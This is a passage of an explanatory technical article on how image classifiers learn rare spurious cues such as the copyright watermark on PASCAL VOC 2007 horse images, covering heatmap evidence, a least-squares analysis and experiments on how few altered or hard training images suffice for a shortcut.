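# Rare spurious cues in training data: how models learn them and why checks miss them

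## What a rare spurious cue is, and the watermark in PASCAL VOC horse images

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "horse" or "boat", to a photograph. Its developers collect photographs that people have already labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its output matches those labels. The procedure doesn't specify which properties of a photograph the program must use. If nearly all the boats in the collection are afloat, then water along the bottom edge of a photograph is a good sign of a boat. A classifier that relies on this sign will do well on further photographs from the same source but badly on a boat in dry dock.

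Some spurious cues are common, such as water in images of boats. A rare one, such as a logo or a caption, may appear in only a small share of the training images but almost always with the same label. A model can learn rare cues too, and they are harder to catch because most images don't contain them, so a check on those images finds nothing wrong. The best-known case is a copyright watermark on about a fifth of the horse images in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs that computer vision researchers used for years to compare classifiers.

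### Cues, core features and shortcuts

A *cue* is any feature of an input that a model could use to predict the label. The *core features* are the cues that people want the model to use, such as the shape of a horse. A *spurious correlation* is an association between a cue and a label that holds in the dataset but is not what the task is about. The class associated with the cue is the cue's *target class*. A *shortcut* is a spurious correlation that a trained model relies on. Researchers also call relying on a shortcut Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse of around 1900 that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioners' faces.

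These definitions largely follow *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that tries to organize the field's vocabulary. According to the survey, whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task, not on how strong the correlation is, so even a perfect correlation can be spurious. For example, the background of a bird photograph is spurious if the task is to tell species apart by their anatomy, but core if the task is to tell habitats apart.

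The survey also sorts spurious correlations by where they come from. Some exist in the world. Waterbirds, for example, do spend more time on water. Others come from how someone collected the data, and the survey's example is a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird images. The horse watermark is of this second kind, which makes it worse in one respect than water is as a cue for boats. A boat detector that relies on water will still be right about most boats outside the dataset, but horse images from elsewhere don't have the watermark.

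Counting images can establish that a dataset contains a spurious correlation, but not that a model trained on it has a shortcut. A shortcut is a property of a particular trained model, and two models trained on the same images may differ in whether they have one.

### Three things "rare" can mean

The watermark appears on a fifth of the horse images but only about one in ninety training images, so it can seem either fairly common or negligible. It therefore helps to distinguish three quantities.

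*Class prevalence*, written $p$, is the share of the target class's images that carry the cue. *Dataset frequency*, written $\gamma$, is the share of all training images that carry it. *Exclusivity*, written $e$ here, is the share of cue-bearing images that belong to the target class. If the target class makes up a share $\pi$ of the dataset, then

$$\gamma = \frac{p\,\pi}{e}.$$

Out of $N$ images, $p\pi N$ belong to the target class and carry the cue. Exclusivity $e$ is the share of all cue-bearing images that belong to the target class, so the total number of cue-bearing images is $p\pi N / e$.

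*The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2007 (VOC2007) Development Kit*, by the competition organisers Everingham and Winn (2007), lists 287 images with horses among the 5,011 images for training and validation, so $\pi$ is 5.7%. For *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) went through the data and found similar watermarks on approximately 20% of all images containing horses, which gives the estimate of $p$. Their estimate covers the training and test images together. If it holds for the training half, about 57 of the 287 horse images carry a watermark, which is 1.1% of the 5,011 images.

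Nobody seems to have published an exact figure for exclusivity. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the tags "appear distinctively on horse images", which suggests a value close to 1, but they give no count for the other nineteen classes. If exclusivity is 1, the rule "watermark, therefore horse" is always right in training, whereas guessing "horse" for every image is right 5.7% of the time. If another 57 images without horses carried the same mark, exclusivity would fall to 0.5 and dataset frequency would rise to 2.3%. A watermarked image would still be almost nine times as likely as an average one to contain a horse, so the cue would still be useful to a classifier.

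Class prevalence alone does not determine how many images contain a cue. A mark on 20% of the "person" images in the same dataset would appear on about 400 training images, or 8% of the total, while a mark on 20% of the sheep images would appear on only 19. Class prevalence also does not measure whether the cue helps predict the class. If a logo appeared on a random fifth of all 5,011 images, $p$ for horses would again be 0.2, but exclusivity would equal the horses' share of the dataset, 5.7%, and the logo would carry no information about horses. The horse watermark is fairly common within its class, very uncommon in the dataset, and, as far as anyone has reported, close to exclusive to horse images.

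### How the watermark got into the dataset

PASCAL VOC was a yearly competition in object recognition. For each of twenty classes, entrants had to say whether an image contained an object of that class, or where in the image the object was. In *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues describe how they built the 2007 edition. They downloaded 500,000 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr by keyword; for horses the keywords included "gallop", "dressage", "steeplechase" and "equestrian". They preferred Flickr to photographs by vision researchers, who tend to put the object large and well lit in the middle of the frame. They removed near-duplicates, and annotators then went through 44,269 images, 9,963 of which are in the dataset.

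The queries did not restrict who had taken the pictures, so the dataset included many images by a single photographer at a single gymkhana, a riding event. The organisers suggested, in print by 2010, that such "unwanted regularities" may have helped entrants do well at locating horses. They planned to spread the searches over time for 2008, but they did not mention a watermark. None of the papers on the case connects the gymkhana photographer with the watermark, although the hurdles in many of the horse images are consistent with a connection. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says only that the horse images from Flickr very often carried a copyright mark.

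Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) first reported the watermark as a cue in *Analyzing Classifiers*, some eight years after the dataset's release. (Sebastian Bach later published as Sebastian Lapuschkin, so the 2015 and 2019 papers share their first author and most of their team.) *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* suggests that the delay arose because nobody had systematically searched thousands of images for this kind of artefact. That is probably right, although people had looked at the images. Annotators followed written guidelines to draw boxes around the objects in every image, and one of the organisers then checked each annotation for mistakes and omitted objects. So at least one person, and very likely two, had looked carefully at each watermarked horse, but they were looking for objects rather than captions.

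### The classifier that used it

Bach and colleagues compared a deep neural network, the type of model then becoming dominant in computer vision, with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that was still competitive. An entry with a closely related representation had come third in 17 of the 20 classes in the 2007 contest. The description of the Fisher vector classifier below uses the settings that Lapuschkin and colleagues report.

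1. Scale the image so that no side exceeds 480 pixels, and convert it to grey.
2. At closely spaced points all over the image, summarise the small patch around each point as 128 numbers that record the edges in it (a SIFT descriptor), and compress these to 80.
3. Compare each patch with a vocabulary of 256 typical patches. The vocabulary is a statistical model, a Gaussian mixture, fitted beforehand to patches from the training images, and each entry has a mean and a spread.
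4. For each of the 256 entries, average over all patches how strongly they match the entry and how they deviate from its mean and its spread. This list of averages is the Fisher vector, and it has about 41,000 numbers.
5. Do step 4 for eight areas separately: the whole image, three strips and four quarters. Join the results into one list of about 330,000 numbers.
6. Multiply each number by a learned weight and add everything up. If the total is above zero, the answer is "horse".

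Step 6 uses a linear support vector machine, a standard method, to choose a separate set of weights for each class. The system therefore consists of twenty yes-or-no detectors.

Step 5 is the one that favours a watermark, because the bottom left quarter of the image has its own stretch of the list. A mark that photographers or software always print in the same corner and the same lettering therefore leaves much the same trace in the same places of the list every time. Horses vary more, since they can face left or right, be near or far, and have a rider or not. Lapuschkin and colleagues similarly argue that dividing the image into areas makes the classifier more likely to rely on whichever stretch of the list correlates best with the label, and they add that VOC 2007 is a small dataset without much variety. Both points are plausible, but the researchers did not test either one, for instance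 by training the same classifier without the eight areas.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues made heatmaps to find out what the two models were using. A *heatmap* shows how much each pixel of one input contributed to the model's output. Their method, *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), passes the output score back through the model, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels.

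The idea that holds the method together is a conservation rule. If $f(x)$ is the model's output for image $x$ and $R_p$ is the score of pixel $p$ (a subscript here, unrelated to class prevalence), then

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x).$$

The pixel scores are shares of the output, in other words. A positive share is evidence for the class and a negative share is evidence against it. To get there, each unit $j$ in the model hands its relevance $R_j$ down to the units $i$ that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. With $z_{ij}$ for the contribution of $i$ to $j$, the rule is

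$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j.$$

For any fixed $j$ the fractions add up to 1, so the total relevance is the same at every layer from the output to the pixels. If a unit has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the inputs receive 4.5 and 1.5.

The rule gives an absurd picture of what mattered when contributions nearly cancel. If the two inputs contributed 3 and −2.9, their sum is 0.1, and the rule assigns them 180 and −174, which still add up to 6. The usual remedy is to add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the size of the denominator. With $\epsilon = 1$, the two inputs get about 16.4 and −15.8, but these shares add up to only about 0.5, so most of the 6 has disappeared. Bach and colleagues had this problem with Fisher vectors, whose entries can be positive or negative. They chose the stabilised rule (with $\epsilon = 100$) because it gave the best heatmaps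 in their comparison, and they acknowledge that it violates conservation. The sum rule therefore holds only approximately for their Fisher vector model, and the heatmaps show where the evidence lies better than they show how much of it there is.

For the Fisher vector classifier, the backward pass has three stages. First, it divides the final score, a weighted sum of the 330,000 numbers, by giving each number its weight times its value, plus an equal share of the constant term. The stabilised rule then distributes each number's relevance over the patches that produced it. Finally, each patch's relevance is spread evenly over its pixels, which makes these heatmaps blurrier than the deep network's. To check the heatmaps, Bach and colleagues scrambled image regions in order of relevance and found that the classifier's score fell faster than when they scrambled regions in random order. This test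 does not settle whether heatmaps are trustworthy in general, but the argument in the horse case does not rest on them alone.

### Near-equal scores and different evidence

The competition measured performance by average precision. For the horse class, a detector ranks all test images by their horse score. At any point in the ranking, precision is the share of images so far that contain a horse, and recall is the share of all horses found so far. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at eleven levels of recall, from 0 to 100%. A perfect ranking gives 100%.

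For "horse", the Fisher vector classifier reached 80.45% and the deep network 81.60%. Anyone choosing between the models for this class would have called it a tie. The other animals in the results of Bach and colleagues look quite different:

| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% |
| Cat | 59.92% | 81.10% |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% |
| Cow | 47.60% | 61.10% |
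| Bird | 45.90% | 80.77% |
| Dog | 42.28% | 76.17% |

The older model trails by 13 to 35 points on every other animal, and its score for horses is 20 points above that for its next best animal. In hindsight, that looks like a warning. But the watermark does not explain the whole gap, since four fifths of the horse images do not have one. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a large part of the remaining horse images came from show jumping, where the classifier relied heavily on the hurdles.

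On a watermarked horse image, the deep network's heatmap showed relevance on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's showed it almost entirely in the bottom left corner. The researchers noticed the copyright tag only after the heatmap led them to look closely at that corner. The same corner stood out when they averaged heatmaps over a sample of images from the horse class, which showed that the first image was not an isolated case.

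Another of their measurements did much less to single out the horses. For each image, they divided the average positive relevance per pixel outside the object's bounding box by the average inside it, so a high ratio means the classifier relied heavily on the surroundings. In discussing the classes where the Fisher vector classifier did this most, they name boats and aeroplanes, followed by a group of indoor classes, but not horses. Water appears under almost every boat, and the classifier used it almost every time. Averaging the ratio over a whole class reveals a habit like that more easily than one that shows on a fifth of the images.

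A heatmap shows which parts of an image a model seems to rely on. To show that the watermark affected the model's output, researchers had to change the watermark and leave the rest of the image alone. A *paired edit test* compares a model's outputs on the same image with and without the cue. The papers on the horse case include tests that remove the watermark and tests that add it.

In the first direction, the researchers removed the watermark from horse images that the Fisher vector classifier had classified correctly. The classifier then missed the horse. The hot spot in the corner of its heatmap disappeared, while the rest of the map stayed the same. This shows that the classifier had not switched to using the horse itself, and what remained in the picture was not enough for it to detect one. The same edit changed neither the deep network's answer nor its heatmap.

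To test the reverse, Lapuschkin and colleagues composed an image of a sports car on a green meadow. The horse detector correctly found no horse, but after they pasted the watermark into the corner, it detected one.

The detailed description of this experiment shows a change in the output of the horse detector, one of twenty independent detectors in the system. Accounts of the experiment usually say that the label switched from "car" to "horse", as does the main text of the 2019 paper. Horses often stand on grass, so the meadow may already have made the picture closer to "horse" than a car in a street would have been, leaving less for the watermark to change. Because the meadow is in both versions and only the watermark differs, the result still shows that the watermark changed the output for this image, but not that it would do so for any image.

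The published edits are also only a handful of examples, and the papers do not report how often such edits change the classifier's output. By the 20% estimate, about 55 of the 274 horse images in the test set carry the mark, but the papers do not report how many of those the classifier would miss without it. The heatmaps, the class average and the edits in both directions establish beyond reasonable doubt that the Fisher vector classifier had a shortcut. These experiments do not show how much of its 80.45% score depended on that shortcut.

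### Why the deep network's indifference proves little

The two models differed in much more than their design, and at least three of the other differences could explain the result even if deep networks are not immune to the cue. Bach and colleagues lean towards the view that deep networks rely on the horse while older methods rely on the caption. They suggest that the network's higher overall accuracy removes its need for context, and that learning many classes at once favours features of natural objects over low-level ones such as copyright text.

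The most serious is that the two classifiers learned from different images. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained the Fisher vector classifier on VOC 2007 and fine-tuned the already trained network (adjusted it to the new task) on VOC 2012. According to *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Homepage*, the organisers issued new classification images each year up to 2008 and then began adding to the previous year's set, so the 2012 images do not include those of 2007. From 2008 on, the organisers also deliberately spread their searches over time to avoid runs of pictures from one event. Lapuschkin and colleagues do not say whether the watermark occurs in VOC 2012, and their figure of 20% is for the 2007 images. It may be absent from the 2012 images, or much rarer. If it is absent, it is unsurprising that the network does not respond to it, because the network did not see it during fine-tuning.

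The network had also been pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection with 1,000 classes, including "zebra" and "sorrel", a kind of horse. Lapuschkin and colleagues think this was decisive because the network already had features that respond to the look of horses and, loosely speaking, only had to relabel them. This is a good explanation of why this network ignored this watermark, but it gives little reason to expect pretraining to prevent such problems in general, because ImageNet contains watermarks too. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes a VGG16, a widely used deep network, that learned from ImageNet to recognise cartons partly by the watermarks in Chinese characters on many carton photographs.

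The researchers also gave the network smaller images, 256 pixels on the longer side against up to 480 for the Fisher vector classifier, so small lettering lost nearly half its height and width. They padded each image to a square by repeating its border pixels, then cut 227-pixel crops from the four corners and the centre and added a mirror image of each. Half the training crops would therefore have shown any watermark backwards and on the other side. A watermark would still be visible after these steps, but it would be a less regular signal. The carton photographs often have a web address or time stamp in the bottom right corner too. According to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, models are unlikely to use these marks, because the usual preparation of ImageNet images crops that corner away.

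Nobody varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell which of them mattered. However, there is direct evidence that the network used another spurious cue. Lapuschkin and colleagues later clustered its heatmaps, a method they call spectral relevance analysis, and found that it recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the image borders, which is mostly plain blue in aeroplane pictures.

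Other deep networks have also learned the horse watermark. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020) trained a network for anomaly detection, the task of flagging inputs that do not belong. They treated ImageNet pictures as normal and the VOC horses as anomalous, so a network working as intended would highlight the horse. On some images, the trained network instead gave high scores to the watermark in the lower left corner and low scores to everything else. On others, it highlighted bars and fences. The setup was unusual because the network had to separate VOC horses from ImageNet pictures in general, so any feature peculiar to the VOC horses, including the watermark, would have helped.

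An experiment in *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) is closer to the original comparison. It used a VGG16 trained on VOC 2007, the dataset known to contain the watermark. The method treats the network's weights as uncertain, draws many versions of them and makes an LRP heatmap for each. It can then take the 5th percentile for every pixel, a value that 95% of the versions exceed, so pixels that still stand out are relevant in nearly all of them. The watermark in the bottom left corner stood out. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) reports the same for two horse images, and in one of them the rider stood out as well. These heatmaps show relevance on the watermark in a deep network trained on the 2007 images, but they cover only a few pictures and lack the removal and insertion edits that made the Fisher vector case so convincing.

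## Judging whether a model will learn a cue it sees in few examples

The Fisher vector classifier learned the horse watermark from about 57 of 5,011 training images. Frequency alone is a poor guide to whether a model will learn a similar cue in another dataset. That also depends on how clearly the cue stands out, whether images of other classes carry it, and how well the model can classify the images that contain it without using the cue.

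### How a few images move a weight

For each image, the training procedure subtracts the model's output from the label to get the *residual*. If the label is 1 and the output is 0.7, the residual is 0.3. In a simple model, the procedure then changes each weight in proportion to the residual times the value of that weight's feature. Suppose one feature measures how much the bottom left corner looks like a watermark. On an image without a watermark, this feature is close to zero, so the image hardly changes the weight, however wrong the output is. On a watermarked horse image whose output is too low, the weight goes up.

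If only horse images have the watermark, nearly every change to the watermark's weight is an increase. Each watermarked horse that the model does not yet fully recognise by its shape adds to the weight, and no watermarked boats or sofas reduce it. Common cues usually have counterexamples. Many photographs show water without a boat, and whenever the boat detector scores one of them too high, the weight on water goes down. A rare cue can easily have no counterexamples, and the 99% of images that lack the cue do not count as counterexamples.

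Two things still limit the weight. As the weight grows, the output for watermarked horses approaches the label, so the residual shrinks and the weight changes more slowly. The feature is also not exactly zero on other images, because gravel or a fence in the corner can look a little like lettering. A large weight therefore causes errors on images without a watermark, which outnumber the watermarked ones by almost ninety to one.

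### How much of the cue a least-squares model learns

Least squares is a standard way of fitting a model that picks the weights with the smallest average squared residual. It makes the trade-off between these effects easy to calculate. Suppose that the model already has its weights for the core features and that these stay fixed. They leave an average residual $r$ on the cue-bearing images and an average of zero on the rest. The cue feature has the value $s$ on images with the cue and 0 on the others, plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ on every image. If a share $\gamma$ of the images carry the cue, a weight $w$ on the cue feature gives an average squared error of

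$$L(w) = \gamma\,(r - ws)^2 + \sigma^2 w^2 + \text{constant}.$$

The first term is the error that remains on the cue-bearing images, and it falls as $ws$ approaches $r$. The second is the error that the noise adds to all images, and it grows with the weight. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so $\gamma s(r - ws) = \sigma^2 w$, and therefore

$$w = \frac{\gamma s r}{\gamma s^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

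The learned effect is the amount that the cue adds to the output when it is present, which is $ws$. Writing $S = s^2/\sigma^2$ for the cue's signal-to-noise ratio gives

$$ws = r\,\frac{\gamma S}{\gamma S + 1}.$$

A value of $S = 1{,}000$ means that the cue is about 32 times as large as the typical noise. Nobody has measured $S$ for the horse watermark, so the figures here only illustrate how the formula behaves:

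| Dataset frequency $\gamma$ | Meaning | $\gamma S$ | Learned effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 image in 10,000 | 0.1 | 9% of $r$ |
| 0.001 | 1 image in 1,000 | 1 | 50% of $r$ |
| 0.011 | about 1 image in 90, like the horse watermark | 11 | 92% of $r$ |

Frequency matters a lot when $\gamma S$ is below 1 but very little when it is well above 1. Doubling the frequency from 0.01% to 0.02% raises the effect from 9% to 17% of $r$, but doubling it from 1.1% to 2.2% raises the effect only from 92% to 96%. Similarly, if someone deleted half of the watermarked horses, the effect would still be 85% of $r$.

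The effect can't exceed $r$, however common the cue is. If the core features already account for the images with the cue, $r$ is zero and the model does not learn the cue. The same watermark can therefore become a shortcut in a weak model but not in a strong one. Bach and colleagues similarly suggested that their deep network was accurate enough to do without context.

$r$ also depends on how exclusive the cue is to one class. If images of other classes carry the cue too, $r$ is the average residual over all cue-bearing images, including negative residuals where the score is too high. If the 57 watermarked horse images each have a residual of 0.4 and $S = 1{,}000$, the learned effect is 0.37. Adding 57 watermarked images without horses, each with a residual of −0.1, lowers the average to 0.15 and the learned effect to 0.14, even though the watermark is now twice as common.

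The derivation keeps the core weights fixed, whereas real training adjusts all the weights together. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, analyse a two-class linear model that fits the core feature and the cue jointly. When images with the cue are rare, solving their equations gives the same expression. (Their printed solution differs because in two places it has the strength of the cue where the strength of the core feature should be.) It also follows from their equations that $r$ is about $1/(1+T)$, where $T$ is the signal-to-noise ratio of the core feature, so a core feature with $T = 9$ leaves a residual of 0.1 for the cue to explain. They describe the steep rise near $\gamma = 0$ as a phase transition, and they state that they do not claim the analysis generalises to neural networks.

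### Training networks with 0 to 5,000 altered images

Yang and colleagues tested neural networks by adding artificial cues to three standard image collections with ten classes each: MNIST (60,000 training images of handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (60,000 of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). In each experiment they picked a target class, such as the digit zero, and added the same pattern to a random sample of its training images. They altered 0, 1, 3, 5, 10, 20, 100, 2,000 or 5,000 images in the first two collections, and at most 1,000 in CIFAR-10. No other class received the pattern, so exclusivity was 1.

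They used seven patterns. Three were small marks of increasing strength. Three were fields of random noise covering the whole image, drawn once and kept fixed, with pixel values of up to 0.25, 0.5 or 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The seventh resembled the core feature of a different class, the digit one. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST they trained a plain network with two hidden layers, in which every unit of the first layer has its own weight for every pixel. For CIFAR-10 they used ResNet20, a small convolutional network, which applies the same local filters across the image. They repeated each training run with five random seeds.

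Their *spurious score* is a paired edit test over the whole test set. Let $f_c(x)$ be the probability that the network gives to the target class $c$ for image $x$, and let $x'$ be the same image with the pattern added. The score is the share of test images for which

$$f_c(x') - f_c(x) > \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is 1 divided by the number of classes, so 0.1 here. An image counts if the pattern raises the probability of "zero" from 2% to 13%, although the network would still give it the same label as before.

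With the strongest noise pattern, the spurious score rose significantly between zero and three altered images in all six combinations of dataset and target class. In some cases a single altered image among 60,000 was enough. But this pattern was full-contrast noise over the entire picture, which is nearly the most conspicuous cue one could add. The weaker patterns needed more images. Yang and colleagues measured each pattern's strength as the average distance between an image with it and the same image without it. Across the seven patterns, the correlation between strength and average spurious score was 0.91 for MNIST, 0.84 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.98 for CIFAR-10.

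The least-squares formula predicts this kind of relationship because $S$ grows with the square of the cue's strength. On CIFAR-10, the strength was 0.84 for the faintest small mark and 23.2 for the strongest noise pattern, a ratio of about 28. If noise in the data affected both patterns similarly, $S$ would differ by a factor of about 760, and the faint mark would have to appear on that many times more images to have the same effect.

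A watermark is more like the small marks than the noise, and the kind of network made a large difference for small marks. With the strongest of the three marks, only the plain networks learned the cue from fewer than 100 images. A convolutional network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST needed somewhat more, and the ResNets and a VGG16 on CIFAR-10 did not learn it. The plain networks were also the least affected when Yang and colleagues blanked out randomly chosen pixels, with an average probability of about 0.9 for the right class after losing half of the pixels. This is evidence against their suggestion that a network which reacts strongly to a few pixels will also react strongly to a small pattern.

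A simpler explanation is that a plain network has separate weights for the corner, much as the Fisher vector classifier has a separate part of its list for each area of the image. The CIFAR-10 networks also trained on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the images, so a mark's position varied. Yang and colleagues did not test the architectures with and without the shifting and mirroring, so the results don't show that convolutional networks are safe from small cues. The VGG16 in the previous section that put relevance on the horse watermark and the carton watermarks in ImageNet are both reasons for caution.

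The number of parameters did not predict which networks learned the cue. The convolutional network had 50% more parameters than the smallest plain network but was less susceptible. Training settings had some influence. Adam, a popular optimiser, led to slightly higher scores than stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small batch of examples. According to *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*, larger learning rates and smaller batches reduce reliance on shortcuts. Yang and colleagues found that weight penalties and added input noise also weakened the cue's effect.

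#### Natural contexts

Artificial patterns might be unusually easy to learn, so the researchers also ran nine trials with photographs from NICO++, a collection that labels each picture with an object and a context, such as autumn, dim light, grass or water. For each trial they picked one context, removed every training image that had it, and then put back a chosen number of those images, all from one target class. For example, every autumn picture in the training set might show an aeroplane. They trained a ResNet50, pretrained on ImageNet, on these images and counted how many test images of other classes in the same context it assigned to the target class.

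In five of the nine trials, adding ten such images, about 0.02% of the training set, produced significantly more of these errors than adding none. With 100 images, every trial that used dim light or grass showed the effect. The comparison is fair because the control network had not seen the context in training either. The result also weakens the idea that pretraining protects a network from rare cues. But a context like autumn affects most of the picture, so it is more like the noise patterns than a mark in the corner.

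#### Effects on accuracy

Clean accuracy hardly changed. Across all networks, patterns and numbers of altered images, it ranged from 97.6% to 98.3% on MNIST, 85.9% to 90.3% on Fashion-MNIST and 87.6% to 89.3% on CIFAR-10. The formula for the least-squares model explains this result, because the cue changes the output by $ws$ where it is present and by almost nothing where it is absent, and the clean test images do not contain it.

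Yang and colleagues measured cue-inserted accuracy by adding the pattern to every test image outside the target class. They left out the target class because the cue can only help there. Accuracy began to fall noticeably between about 10 and 100 altered training images. They give this as 0.001% to 0.01% of the training data, but 10 to 100 images out of 60,000 are 0.017% to 0.17%. That is still far below the horse watermark's 1.1%.

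It thus takes fewer altered images to raise the spurious score than to lower accuracy, since a rise of 0.1 in the probability of one class seldom changes the label. But the strongest noise pattern lowered accuracy even for networks that had never seen it in training, presumably because it covers much of the image. Low accuracy on images with the cue inserted is therefore not enough to show that a network learned the cue, without a comparison to a network trained on no images containing it.

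#### Effects on privacy

A rare cue can also reveal what was in the training data. Yang and colleagues mention a face classifier whose training set included a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier rated other people's pictures as more likely to be "Tony Blair" if they had a pink background, so an outsider could have used such pictures to infer that Blair's picture was in the training set.

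They tested this kind of leak with a *membership inference attack*, in which a second model uses a classifier's outputs to predict whether a given image was in the classifier's training data. They trained the attacking model on the outputs of a stand-in classifier whose training images they knew, then applied it to the real one. When only a few training images carried the pattern, the attack was generally more accurate on those images than on images overall. If someone's photograph is one of the few with a particular background, an attacker may therefore be better able to tell that it was in the training data, even if the classifier never mislabels anything.

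### Hard images teach the cue

In the least-squares formula, the residual $r$ matters at least as much as frequency. Mulchandani and Kim (2025) tested a closely related idea in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, though they don't use the formula. They trained a ResNet20 on the ordinary CIFAR-10 images and recorded each image's error after ten rounds of training, as a measure of how hard the image is to classify from its core features. They then added a vertical line through the middle of 100 images of one class (2% of the class and 0.2% of the training set) and trained a new network. They did this once with the 100 easiest images of the class and once with the 100 hardest.

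To measure reliance on the line, the researchers added it to all test images of a second class and counted how many the network assigned to the first. Almost all the images changed class when the line had been on the hardest training images, but almost none did when it had been on the easiest, even with a broader line. Both networks had seen the same cue the same number of times. In further runs with groups of 100 images of intermediate difficulty, reliance grew more than proportionally with difficulty.

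With the easy images, the network learned the line in the first few rounds and misclassified many test images because of it, but these errors became rare in the second half of training. With the hard images, they stayed as frequent or increased. At the start, $r$ is large for every image because the network cannot yet recognise anything. As the network learns the core features better, $r$ falls to near zero for the easy images, and the cue is no longer useful for them, but $r$ stays large for the hard images.

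Mulchandani and Kim repeated the experiment with text. They used MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They removed all examples with negation words, then added the word "never" to the end of 100 contradictions out of 191,504 training examples (0.05%). They also added "never" to test examples of the other two classes. Accuracy on the worst-affected group was 67.42% for a model that had seen no such cue, 55.22% when the word had been on the easiest 100 examples, and 1.04% when it had been on the hardest 100. They conclude that easy examples do not contribute to the shortcut, but accuracy fell 12 points when the cue was on easy examples, so it would be more accurate to say that they contribute much less than hard ones.

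There is also some evidence from a natural cue. Using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the two researchers built a dataset for telling men from women in which only men wore glasses. Accuracy on women with glasses improved when they removed the hardest 10% of the training images with glasses. It did not improve when they started with the easiest and removed up to 97% of those images, which made the cue more than thirty times rarer. The cue's original frequency is unclear, because the paper gives the share of men with glasses as 10% in one place and 50% in another. *Better than Balancing* also reports that particular training examples account for a disproportionate part of a model's reliance on a spurious correlation, and that removing them reduces this reliance.

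An auditor should therefore count the images that carry the cue and also check whether they are hard to classify without it. A watermark on clear side views of horses is less worrying than one on pictures in which the horse is small, cropped or behind a fence. No one has published this comparison for the PASCAL VOC images. It is safer to measure difficulty with a model that has not trained on the cue, using copies of the images with the cue removed. The finished model's errors are a misleading measure, because a strong cue makes the images that carry it look easy. In one of Mulchandani and Kim's artificial settings, with a strong cue on randomly chosen images, nearly all the images with the cue ended up in the easier half of the data.

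The type of training also affects how long an image keeps contributing to learning the cue. Most neural networks minimise cross-entropy, for which the relevant residual is 1 minus the probability given to the right label. This residual gets very small for easy images but never reaches zero. In the support vector machine used by the Fisher vector classifier, an image stops affecting the weights once its score passes a set margin. Many of the watermarked horse images in the training set may have stayed at or below that margin, and so kept affecting the weights, because the classifier was fairly poor at recognising animals.

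### Why simple cues come first

Mulchandani and Kim saw the cue appear early in training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that this must happen in one carefully defined case. Each example is a list of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers are equal, a rule known as XOR. The third number is the cue, and it agrees with the label in all but a share $\lambda$ of the examples. The remaining numbers are random. The model is a neural network with one hidden layer, trained with SGD.

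The cue has an early advantage because it is a single number that predicts the label by itself. The first two numbers are useless separately, so the network has to combine them before they reduce the error. At first, both features grow by a similar percentage per step, but the cue also gets an extra push that is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, so it soon determines the output. Once the network fits most examples well, their residuals become tiny, and so do the updates that would teach it the actual rule. If $\lambda$ is small enough, roughly well below $1/\log d$, the network ends up right on nearly all examples where the cue agrees with the label and wrong on nearly all others. This happens even with enough data to learn the XOR rule if the cue were absent.

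With a less reliable cue, the outcome can be better. In the second phase of training, the cue's weight $w$ changes at each step by an amount proportional to

$$w\,\bigl(1 - \lambda - \psi(m)\bigr),$$

where $m$ is the average margin that the cue produces and $\psi(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ turns it into a probability. Growth stops when $\psi(m) = 1 - \lambda$, that is, when the network's confidence in the cue matches how often the cue is right. For $\lambda = 0.1$, that is 90%. The exceptions then keep a large residual and can teach the network the rule. In simulations with 100 input numbers and a sufficiently weak correlation, some hidden units did learn the rule later on, while others kept the cue. LaBonte and Muthukumar have a proof of this only for a simplified version with a single unit.

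The theorem does not cover a watermark on 1% of the images, because in this model every example contains the cue (the third number is always +1 or −1). The first half of the argument should carry over, since a simple and exclusive mark also predicts the label from the start on the images that have it. The second half should not, because about 99% of the images lack the watermark and keep their residuals until the network recognises the objects, so the network still learns the core features from them. That would also explain why Yang and colleagues' networks learned the cue and still had normal clean accuracy.

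### Exceptions that a network memorises

In both the least-squares and XOR models, counterexamples limit learning of the cue. A large network may be able to learn the cue despite them by memorising individual examples. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of this in Waterbirds, an artificial dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. After training a ResNet50, the researchers zeroed up to three of its channels (groups of units that share a filter), choosing those that the error on a group of images was most sensitive to.

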